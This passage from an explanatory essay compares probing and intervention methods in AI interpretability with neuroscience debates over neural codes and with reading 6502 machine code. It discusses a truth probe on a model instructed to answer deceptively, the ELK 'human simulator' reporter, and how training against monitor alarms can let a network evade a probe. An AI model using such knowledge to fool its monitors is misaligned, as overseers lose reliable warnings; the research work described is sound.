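Geiger and colleagues set their network's weights by hand, but ordinary training also produces networks that store information they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, they kept only pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the answer. Probes for tense, which would score 50 per cent by guessing, scored 82.8 per cent on one type of network trained this way and 82.9 per cent on the same type trained on an equal amount of mixed data.

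Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent. They also trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings, after inserting the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

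These experiments show that a network can store information that its task doesn't require. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing it and measuring how much worse the network performed. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's final vectors. They repeated this with new probes trained on what was left until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

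BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any deletion. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Property removed | Accuracy of the probe (always guessing the commonest label) | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | Word prediction after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
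| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but deleting that information did no harm, while deleting part of speech did a great deal of harm. This harm might have come from losing something correlated with part of speech, such as word frequency, an example Barez and colleagues give of how probes can mislead. Elazar and colleagues therefore added the correct part of speech to the damaged vectors and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3 per cent, although the retraining itself accounts for 3 or 4 points. We can learn little from the result for grammatical relations, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors at random was almost as harmful.

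The table's results for phrase boundaries come from BERT's last layer and from an easy task, in which the input included the word BERT had to predict. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. When they hid the word, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent and deleting phrase ends lowered it to 56.2. Random deletions lowered it only to 57.5 and 57.3. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to predict a hidden word from its context.

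A probe can also be accurate at so many layers that its accuracy doesn't help researchers decide where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that was 100 per cent accurate at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B, although interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. A narrower probe, limited to the single direction that the researchers altered, also scored 100 per cent at layer 5, but it was informative throughout layers 0 to 15 and so did not single out layer 5 either.

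In some models, decodability and use go together. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) compares variants of a vision-language model that produce internal "latent" vectors before answering. The more accurately a probe could read the answer from the state where the model settles on it, the more the model depended on the latent vectors, with correlations of −0.92 and −0.98 for two ways of disturbing them. However, the probe read a later state than the one the researchers disturbed. The variants relied most on their latent vectors when the answer was much easier to read from the later state than from the vectors themselves, so a network can depend on a state from which a probe has difficulty reading the answer.

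### Removing features from a truth probe

A probe may also read a mixture of information the model uses and information it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model 1,600 factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and other subjects, and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A linear probe on layer 20 distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

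They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one with 16,384 entries. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active the feature is, then

$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of $w\cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also used gradients to rank the features by their estimated effect on the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though that is about nine times as many as chance would produce.

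To test the features, they subtracted selected ones from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". Removing 16 features from the top of both rankings flipped 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading more, by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips didn't come from a general breakdown in its output.

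The 27 per cent figure depends on the number of features removed. The rate peaked at 31 per cent with 96 shared features and fell to 10 per cent with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. The difference was much smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half: 28 shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, and the same number of probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent. The comparison also somewhat favours the shared features, since Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer.

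Another comparison shows that the probe reflected the model more accurately than the paper's title suggests. Each group in this table has 16 features, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
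| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the model used some of the information the probe read. The most effective group of 16 features was selected using the probe's weights and the features' activity, without any information about the model's output. But a large probe weight alone does not show that a feature drives the model's answers.

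In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, so the flips did not make the model more honest. The shared features therefore seem to make the model more likely to say "True", whether or not the statement is true.

The experiment covered one model, one layer, one dictionary of features and essentially one probe. Tiwari and colleagues tried to repeat it with a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26 per cent of that probe's signal, so removing features could not show what the probe was reading. The Gemma result is a clear example of a probe that reads both features the model uses and features it doesn't, but it doesn't show how common such probes are.

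### Interventions also depend on a code

Interventions are better than probes for testing whether a network uses information, but they also require the researcher to choose an encoding. To change "the country" in a vector, she must first decide which aspect of the vector represents the country. If she can choose any encoding she likes, her interventions can confirm almost any hypothesis.

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe two small systems that illustrate this. Each receives four yes-or-no inputs. The first system checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then returns yes if the two checks agree. The second system has a unit $P$, which records whether the first two inputs match, and a unit $Q$, which holds the final answer. Its output copies $Q$, so $P$ has no effect on the output.

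An outsider can still describe the second system as if it worked like the first. She defines "the last two inputs match" as "$P$ and $Q$ are equal", which is correct for every input. To change this variable alone, she flips $Q$, and the output flips as she predicts. To change only the result for the first two inputs, she has to flip both $P$ and $Q$, which keeps them equal or unequal as before, and the output again flips as predicted. Flipping $P$ alone changes both checks under her code, so she expects the output to stay the same, and it does. All of her experiments succeed because her code coordinates the units in a way that the system itself does not.

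Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm if the code may be any reversible function. Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible codes on language models with random weights. The task was to identify who receives something, as in completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The models could not do the task, but interventions on them matched an algorithm for it 100 per cent of the time.

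Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear codes. That restriction rules out the outsider's code for $P$ and $Q$, since no weighted sum of two yes-or-no values shows whether they are equal. But it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. They also found that as training progressed, simpler codes were enough for a perfect match. A code's simplicity is therefore some evidence that it is the network's own. Finding the later components that read the state in the same way would be stronger evidence.

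### Translating a model or predicting a person

Training data may not determine whether a decoder follows a model's encoding, even when the decoder has full access to the model's states. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. One network, the predictor, receives camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The owner uses it to choose actions that keep the diamond in view. But some actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor forecasts the footage correctly by predicting that tampering will occur, its internal states contain information that the footage doesn't show.

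To extract this information, the owner trains a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal states. People supply the correct answers for cases they can judge confidently. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" extracts only the footage and the actions, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

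| Case | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The camera shows a theft | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Undetectable tampering hides a theft | No reliable label | Stolen | Safe |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so training loss gives no reason to prefer either. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. The simulator receives the predictor's internal states but uses only the information in them that a person could have learned from the plan and the predicted footage. Its owner therefore has white-box access but learns roughly what a careful black-box observer would.

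The translator's task may be difficult because the predictor might not represent the world as people do. In one example, people think about where the diamond is, while the predictor records what occupies each point in space. The translator can search those points for the diamond, but a different predictor might work with atoms, or with concepts that have no simple relation to human ones. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the right correspondence between the predictor's concepts and human ones "ontology identification".

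"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes several ways to favour a reporter that translates what the system knows, along with possible failures of each. For example, the person who plans a hidden theft could label it, since she knows what happened. Her label would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a person who checks for every trick that humans can understand. That reporter would still miss tampering based on physics that no human knows.

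Another proposal penalises complicated reporters, because a simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues thought it more promising because a translator could reuse work the predictor had already done.

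Training could also penalize a reporter for reading states that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the footage last, so a translator should be able to answer earlier. But if a robber disables the camera first and decides afterwards whether to steal the diamond, what people will believe is determined before the truth is. The penalty then favors a reporter that reports the belief.

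These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they use simplified predictors that reason with explicit networks of probabilities. Their cases still show that accuracy on human labels can't establish which reporter training has produced. The same limit applies to a truth probe trained only on statements that people can check. It may have learned to recognise what the model treats as true or what people would call true, and only testing it on statements where the two differ could show which.

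### Probes as warning signals

The argument for following a system's own encoding applies when a reading is meant to explain the system's behaviour. People also read activations for other reasons, and someone who only wants a warning may not care whether the model uses what a probe detects. Similarly, a doctor can recognise measles from a rash even though the rash doesn't cause the fever.

Privacy is the clearest case in which decodable information matters even if the model does not use it. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe on the speech model wav2vec2-base identified speakers with a balanced accuracy of 94.5 per cent. Someone who stole the activations could use any decoder, so the harm would not depend on whether the model itself uses the speaker's identity. Ravichander and colleagues similarly point out that a system that reuses another network's activations may use information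 that the original network ignored.

Probes can also narrow down the cause of an error. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), models often chose the wrong answer from several candidates in their context. When they did, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer 74 per cent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The right answer was therefore usually decodable even though the models did not use it, so a researcher could concentrate on why they failed to select it.

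A monitoring probe only needs to score good and bad behaviour differently in the situations where people use it. The agent monitors that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained did this well, and they are useful as alarms even without an explanation of how the agents work. The owner can directly measure how often a monitor misses bad behaviour or raises a false alarm, provided the test cases resemble the cases that arise in use.

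A probe that reads something merely correlated with a behaviour is less dependable when conditions change. For example, lie detectors have flagged correct answers that were in the wrong format. A probe that reads what causes the behaviour is more likely to keep working, though the model might produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism.

Training a model to avoid alarms creates a more serious problem. Suppose a monitor reads the first unit of the three-unit adding network, and the network doesn't use that unit's value. Training that penalises alarms could set the unit's incoming weights to zero, which would stop the alarms without changing the network's answers. If the monitor read the second unit, training could stop the alarms only by changing the network's answers or by moving the computation of the sum elsewhere. Evasion is therefore harder, though still possible, when the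 monitor reads a state that the network uses.

A probe that reads only information the system does not use will not help a developer change the system's behaviour. In the three-unit network, she could set the first unit to any value and the sum would stay the same.

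## The comparison with neural signalling

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute over decodable and used information. They have recorded from brains for decades and often describe what they find as a "neural code", but they disagree about who or what is supposed to read it.

Neurons affect one another mainly by sending spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. In the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, many neurons fire faster for edges at some angles than at others. To study one, an experimenter shows an animal bars at various angles, counts the spikes and plots the average firing rate against the angle. This plot is the neuron's tuning curve, and the angle with the highest rate is its preferred orientation. Here is an invented example, in spikes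 per second:

| Angle of the bar | Bright bar | Dim bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 2 |
| 30° | 20 | 10 |
| 60° | 40 | 20 |
| 90° | 20 | 10 |
| 120° | 4 | 2 |
| 150° | 2 | 1 |

If a neuron fires fastest when a stimulus is oriented at 60°, many neuroscientists would say that it "codes for" orientation. Romain Brette, in *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, objects that this shows only that the neuron's firing rate varies with orientation. Calling 60° its preferred orientation adds nothing, because some angle will always produce the highest rate.

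To work out the angle from the firing rate, someone needs to know the tuning curve and the kind of stimulus the animal saw. The experimenter knows both because she designed the experiment. If she showed a bright bar and the neuron fired 20 times a second, the bar was at 30° or 90°. The rest of the animal's brain receives the same spikes but has no information about the experimental protocol. Based on this neuron alone, the stimulus could also have been a dim bar at 60°, or something other than a bar.

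Recording more neurons helps distinguish these three cases. A second neuron with the same tuning curve, but centred on 90°, would fire at 4, 40 and 10 spikes per second, so each case would produce a different pair of rates. Brette agrees that the joint activity of many neurons is a more plausible code than a single count. But in *Neural coding* (2019), his reply to critics, he argues that a set of rates has the same basic problem as a single rate, because it stands for an angle only to a reader who already knows how rates and angles correspond.

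Brette's *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) also makes two broader objections. The first is that a code gets its meaning from things whose meaning is already known, whereas an animal has to build its knowledge of the world from relations between its sensations and its actions. The second is that spikes are brief events, not stored text that can be read later. They change other neurons, which in turn affect the neurons that sent the spikes.

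### The experimenter and the cortex as receivers

Some of Brette's critics accept his complaint about the experimenter's point of view but want to keep the idea of neural information. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016), De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues point out that Claude Shannon's theory of communication has a receiver as well as a transmitter and a channel. They argue that most brain research treats the experimenter as the receiver, when researchers should study what the rest of the cortex can receive.

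Their example is a thermostat connected to a heater by a wire. In one design, the heater runs while current flows. In another, each burst of current toggles the heater on or off. In a third, the heater might respond only to the precise timing of pulses. Someone measuring the current would get the same reading in all three systems, but the current's effect would depend on the heater. So no measurement of the wire alone can show what information the current carries.

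An area that receives output from V1 might respond to one neuron's firing rate, to a pattern across many neurons, to the timing of the first spikes or to whether neurons fire together. According to de-Wit and colleagues, V1 sends its output to only a few other visual areas, including V2 and the middle temporal area (MT). A V1 neuron's firing might predict which button a person presses, but the motor cortex, which controls the finger, is very unlikely to receive that neuron's signal directly. If the neuron's firing never affects V2 or another area that V1 projects to, de-Wit and colleagues would not count it as information for the brain, however well it predicts behaviour.

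Brette replies that even this use of "decode" is a metaphor. An experimenter who decodes a firing rate gets an angle, but a neuron that receives spikes only produces more neural activity. This is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't undermine the proposed test, because an experimenter can check whether and how a change in V1 alters V2 without assuming that V2 ever recovers an angle.

His reply also describes a case in which experimenters studied cells that were not sending the signal. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds by comparing their loudness at the two ears. Researchers found brainstem neurons whose firing rate varied steadily with the difference in loudness, and for decades they assumed that these neurons encoded it for the rest of the brain. A 2018 study found that they had mistakenly been recording from local neurons. The neurons that project to other areas respond differently,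 firing only briefly when a sound comes from one side. The earlier recordings contained information about loudness but did not show what other areas received.

### The decoder's dictum

Brain scanning made the question more pressing. Functional MRI measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and researchers train classifiers to predict what a person is seeing from the pattern across many voxels. These classifiers are essentially probes. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the "decoder's dictum", the inference that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it.

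The usual defence of the dictum relies on the simplicity of linear classifiers. A neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so anything a linear classifier can read should also be available to a single neuron in the next area. But Ritchie and colleagues describe linear classifiers as "informationally greedy", because they exploit any difference between conditions, including those the brain doesn't use.

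A typical fMRI voxel in V1 contains around 40,000 neurons with many different preferred orientations, so its average activity should barely depend on the orientation of a stimulus. Classifiers can still decode the orientation from V1 activity, and researchers disagree about why. The voxels might contain slightly uneven mixtures of neurons, or the classifiers might detect large-scale irregularities in how V1 maps the visual field, or the effects of the stimulus's outer edges. V1 does represent orientation, but the classifiers may be succeeding for some other reason.

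The accuracy of a decoder can also mislead about which brain area represents a feature. In one study, a decoder identified visual motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 but only 65 per cent from MT, although most neurons in MT respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 do. Failure to decode can be just as misleading. In monkeys, single neurons in some face-selective areas respond strongly to a face's identity, but classifiers could not recover identity from scans of those areas.

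Researchers can look for evidence that the brain uses decoded information by checking whether that information predicts behaviour. In one experiment, people had to distinguish shapes. Classifiers could identify a shape's category from activity in early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but from activity in a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, only when the person answered correctly. This suggests that people's answers depended on the later area. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence helpful but insufficient, because one area's activity may merely correlate with information that the brain uses in another form elsewhere. They prefer to test a psychological model of how people use the information. For instance, if people judge clear cases faster, activity patterns far from a classifier's boundary should accompany faster responses. Two studies found this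 pattern.

Some of these difficulties come from the scanner and do not affect probes on artificial networks, which read the activations themselves instead of a blurred average. But a linear classifier can still pick up information that the system does not use, as when a probe perfectly decoded a unit that the three-unit adding network ignored.

### Changing what a monkey reports

Electrical stimulation lets researchers do more than decode neural activity. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments on area MT in rhesus monkeys. More than 90 per cent of MT neurons respond selectively to a direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons usually prefer the same direction. A weak current can therefore activate a group of neurons with similar tuning.

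The monkeys watched a cloud of flickering dots for one or two seconds. Some dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest jumped at random. Each monkey then looked towards one of two lights to report the direction, and received a drink if it was right. The task was hard when few dots moved together.

Some of the evidence is the kind that decoding provides. Newsome and colleagues recorded from 60 MT neurons during the task and calculated how well an ideal observer could judge the direction by comparing each neuron's firing with that of an imaginary neuron that preferred the opposite direction. For one neuron, the observer needed 4.4 per cent of the dots to move together to be right 82 per cent of the time, while the monkey needed 6.1 per cent. For 76 per cent of the neurons, the two thresholds were within a factor of two of each other. MT therefore contained enough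 information for the task, but the monkey might still have relied on another area.

An earlier experiment had given evidence that the monkeys used MT. After the researchers destroyed two or three square millimetres of the area with a toxin, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge motion in the affected part of its view. It judged motion normally on the other side and could still tell the orientation of stationary stripes. But damaging MT can't show that the neurons' preferred directions matter to the rest of the brain, because MT might only supply general support that another area needs. The monkey also recovered within a week, with practice.

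In the decisive experiment, the researchers inserted an electrode at a site whose neurons shared a preferred direction. On a random half of the trials, they applied 10-microampere pulses at 200 per second while the dots were visible. If other areas used activity at this site to detect motion in the preferred direction, the current should make the monkey report that direction more often. If the current only disrupted activity, the monkey's answers should become less accurate without consistently favouring that direction.

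They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it moved the monkey's judgements towards the neurons' preferred direction. At one site it had the same effect as adding 7.7 per cent more dots moving in that direction, and at another 20.1 per cent. Stimulating one pair of sites a quarter of a millimetre apart biased the monkey in opposite directions, each towards the preferred direction of the neurons at that site.

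The monkey could have been responding to an urge to move its eyes instead of a change in what it saw. Newsome and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the preferred directions and the positions of the lights varied widely between sites. The current also had little or no effect when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover.

This experiment answers part of Brette's objection. The researchers found the preferred directions using their own protocol, but those directions then predicted how stimulating the neurons would change the monkey's choice. The areas that receive signals from MT must therefore distinguish its neurons in roughly the way the tuning curves do. But each pulse activated many neurons together, so the result doesn't show which feature of their spikes mattered.

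An experiment on touch, published in 1998, came closer to testing that. Monkeys had learned to report whether the second of two vibrations on a fingertip was faster or slower than the first. Neurons in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals tend to fire in time with such vibrations. The researchers replaced the second vibration with electrical pulses applied directly to these neurons. The monkeys still compared the frequencies reliably, although both varied from trial to trial, and their performance was indistinguishable from that with real vibrations. They did almost as well when the pulses came at irregular intervals with the same average frequency. So the judgement did not require perfectly regular timing, even though an experimenter could easily have seen the regular rhythm in the recordings.

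The effect of stimulation also depends on what later areas do with the activity. *Linking neural population formatting to function* compares MT with part of the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions. When researchers stimulated MT, monkeys tended to report a direction midway between the motion on the screen and the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. When they stimulated the prefrontal area, the monkeys reported one direction or the other. An experimenter could decode direction from both areas, but decoding it would not have revealed this difference.

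### Activity that the next area does not follow

Researchers can also study the receiving area directly. In *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace* (2019), Semedo and colleagues recorded from groups of neurons in V1 and V2 at the same time. A neuron's response varies between trials even when the animal sees the same picture. Semedo and colleagues examined which of these variations in V1 correlated with variations in V2.

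Suppose V2 responds only to the summed activity of two V1 neurons. If one neuron's rate rises by 5 spikes per second and the other's falls by 5, V2 receives the same total and its response does not change. An experimenter recording both V1 neurons would see the change in their rates and might find that it carries information about the picture.

With many neurons, the researchers can write the V1 variations as a vector $x$ and the V2 variations as $y$, and fit

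$$y\approx Bx,\qquad \text{rank}(B)=m.$$

Each row of the matrix $B$ holds the weights for predicting one V2 neuron. Limiting the rank to $m$ means that all the V2 predictions must use the same $m$ combinations of V1 activity. If a small $m$ predicts V2 about as well as an unrestricted matrix does, then V2 follows only a few of these combinations. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, a later study with a similar design, compares 37 neurons from V1 with 37 from V2. An unrestricted matrix for these neurons has 1,369 weights, but a matrix that uses only two combinations can be described with at most 148 numbers.

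Semedo and colleagues found that a few patterns of V1 activity were enough to predict activity in V2, and called the space these patterns span a "communication subspace". According to the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019), V1 activity outside this subspace had no correlation with V2. The strongest patterns in V1 were not necessarily the ones that correlated with V2, so an experimenter who looked for the most prominent activity could easily have studied something unrelated to V2. The researchers found no such restriction when they used one group of V1 neurons to predict another V1 group, which makes it less likely that the method created the effect.

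Other brain areas may use V1 activity that V2 ignores. Byron Yu, one of the study's leaders, suggests that V1 could use a different subspace for each area it sends signals to, perhaps sending information about colour to one and about movement to another.

The study measured correlations and did not test how changing activity in V1 affects V2. *Dissecting the contribution of corticocortical projections to shared cortical variability* notes that a communication subspace could reflect direct connections, indirect routes or signals that affect the whole cortex. Some evidence supports direct connections between V1 and V2. *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity* reports that V2 activity followed V1 activity by 2 to 3 milliseconds, about the time a signal needs to travel between them, but only when the two groups of neurons responded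 to the same part of the visual field.

*Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* (Javadzadeh, 2022) describes an experiment in mice that briefly silenced one visual area while recording from another. Each area reliably influenced the other, but the neurons affected kept changing. Feedback to the primary visual cortex (V1) changed even more quickly when the picture shown predicted a reward. A map of what one area receives from another may therefore be accurate only for a particular moment and task.

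### Whether codes can explain a brain

Brette's more general objection is that talk of codes implies a causal chain in which a stimulus produces a code, a later area decodes it, and behaviour follows. But in a real brain, areas influence each other in both directions, and the animal's actions change what it senses next.

Barack and Jaegle (2019) reply in *Codes, Functions, and Causes* that scientists can still assign functions to the parts of such a system. Hearts pump blood and kidneys clean it, although neither has goals apart from those of the animal. They argue that loops do not rule out codes either, since one can describe how each part affects the next and then connect the descriptions in a circle. They add that step-by-step models already approximate many continuous processes well, including handwriting, speech and running. They also think that explaining a mental ability requires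 dividing it into simpler operations until the simplest need no psychological description. They consider encoding and decoding good examples of such operations.

Brette answers with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two would turn if the third were removed, but all three together are stuck. Someone who studied the gears only in pairs would describe every pair correctly without discovering that the machine can't move.

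He also argues that interventions can mislead in the same way. In his example, twelve employees share ten parking spaces. Those who arrive early find a space, and so does a latecomer who starts arriving early, so observation and experiment both show that arriving early causes someone to find a space. The boss concludes that everybody should get up earlier, but there would still be only ten spaces. Brette says that stimulating the visual cortex likewise shows that neural activity has effects, which nobody doubts, but doesn't show that the chain of encoding and decoding is the right model of the brain.

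The gear and parking-space examples show that facts about parts don't add up to an explanation by themselves, but they are weaker as objections to intervention. If the boss made all twelve employees arrive early, he would soon discover his mistake, and someone who fitted the third gear would see the machine jam. Barack and Jaegle can also reply that their method includes putting the parts back together. Whether or not the objections succeed, the MT experiments support the limited claim that, in this task, other areas used activity at a given site as evidence of motion in a particular direction.

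### Four measures of representation

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "representation". Neuroscientists use it for simple correlations as well as stronger relationships, as *What are we talking about?* in The Transmitter points out. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence for representation into four kinds. Ned Block, who devised the conversation machine with stored replies, is a co-author.

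Let $s$ be the feature of interest, such as a bar's orientation, $n$ another feature, such as its brightness, and $r$ the neural response. $H$ stands for entropy, the amount by which something varies, and $I$ for mutual information. The first three measures are

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)},\qquad \text{invariance}=1-\frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}.$$

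Sensitivity is high if someone could infer the orientation from the response. Specificity is high if little besides orientation changes the response. Invariance is high if brightness makes no difference to the response once the orientation is fixed.

Suppose a bar is vertical or horizontal and bright or dim, with all four combinations equally common, and a neuron fires at a different rate for each combination. Orientation has one bit of entropy and the response has two, and they share one bit. The sensitivity is 1, so a decoder could identify the orientation every time. But the specificity is only 0.5 and the invariance is 0, because the response depends just as much on brightness, which a researcher who never varied the brightness would miss.

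Because of the data-processing inequality, sensitivity can't increase as signals pass from the eye to later areas. Specificity and invariance usually increase for complex features, such as what kind of object is in view, so the three measures together are a better guide to where the brain represents something than sensitivity alone.

The fourth kind of evidence is functionality, meaning that later processes use the information. Pohl and colleagues don't give a formula for it because it concerns causes, which correlations can't establish by themselves. For example, activity might spill over from one area into another that has no part in the task. The second area would then carry information about both the stimulus and the animal's choice, even though changing its activity would not affect the choice. They consider direct interventions particularly valuable and use the MT stimulation experiment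 as an example.

In the terms used for artificial networks, decodability corresponds to sensitivity, and use corresponds to functionality. Some doubt that meeting such criteria achieves much. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* reports that John Krakauer and William Ramsey consider an earlier version of the framework too optimistic about how much neural representations help to explain or predict.

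### How far the comparison extends to artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks can do almost everything these neuroscientists could not. They can record every activation exactly, change one without disturbing its neighbours, and repeat a run with the same input and random choices. Semedo and colleagues had to rely on whatever variation the animals' brains produced, whereas someone with a network's weights can create any variation and measure its effect on every later component.

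She can also calculate some communication subspaces instead of estimating them. An attention head in a transformer usually converts the residual stream at each position into much shorter vectors. Many directions in the stream therefore have no effect on that head, and its weight matrices show which ones. As with V1, however, those directions may still affect another component. How a head uses a direction can also depend on the prompt, because attention determines which positions the head takes information from.

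Some of Brette's objections apply to artificial networks more closely than others. A transformer has no spikes, so his points about their timing have no direct equivalent. While a transformer processes a single token, its layers run in a fixed order, much like the chain he says brains lack. Loops appear when the model's own words become part of its input, or when it acts as an agent and its actions change what it reads next.

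His point about the experimenter's knowledge applies in full. A researcher who trains a probe on labelled prompts knows which ones are about European countries, just as the experimenter knows the angle of the bar, but the later layers receive only the vector. Complete recordings don't remove this difficulty, which is one reason researchers have tried neuroscience methods on a computer chip, where they could check the answers.

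The MT experiments suggest how to test a probe's label. Someone who thinks a direction in the residual stream represents "European" can increase the activation along it while the model answers questions about many countries. If later layers use the direction that way, the model should begin to treat Peru or Japan as European, for example when asked about neighbouring countries or the local currency. If its answers only get worse, the model may use the direction to represent something else.

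## The comparison with processors and instruction sets

Engineers know exactly how a computer processor uses its internal states, so a processor shows more clearly than a brain what it takes to interpret such states. For example, five bytes in an old computer's memory might be A9 41 8D 00 02, written in hexadecimal (base 16). The byte 41 is the number 65, which stands for the letter A in a text file but might be a dark shade of grey in a picture.

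On the 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the five bytes are a short program. A processor's instruction set is the list of operations it can carry out and the bit patterns that stand for them. According to masswerk's *6502 Instruction Set*, an online reference, A9 loads the next byte into the accumulator, the register where the chip does most of its arithmetic. 8D stores the accumulator's contents at the address in the next two bytes, which come in reverse order, so 00 02 is address 0200. The program therefore puts 65 into location 0200. If the processor starts one byte later, it carries out different operations.

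| Starting byte | Bytes in each instruction | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| A9 | A9 41 | Load 65 into the accumulator |
| | 8D 00 02 | Store the accumulator at address 0200 |
| 41 | 41 8D | Exclusive-or the accumulator with a byte from memory |
| | 00 | Break off and run an interrupt routine |

The hexadecimal byte 41 can be an instruction to XOR two bytes bit by bit, or it can be the number 65. Which one it is depends on the program counter, a register that holds the address of the current instruction, and not on the byte itself. Once 65 is stored in location 0200, its meaning depends on later instructions, which might print it as a letter or add it to a player's score.

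An outsider who knows the instruction set and the starting address can easily translate the program. MOS Technology, the chip's maker, published the instruction set in its *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Programming Manual* (1976). Only 151 of the 256 possible bytes are documented operations, so someone who starts in the wrong place will often hit an undefined byte and notice the mistake. Someone who uses a probe to read a network's activations in the wrong way gets no such warning, and the probe may even be highly accurate.

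### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. Other researchers had already worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors were connected, using photographs of the silicon. The simulation recorded the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording ran the opening seconds of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

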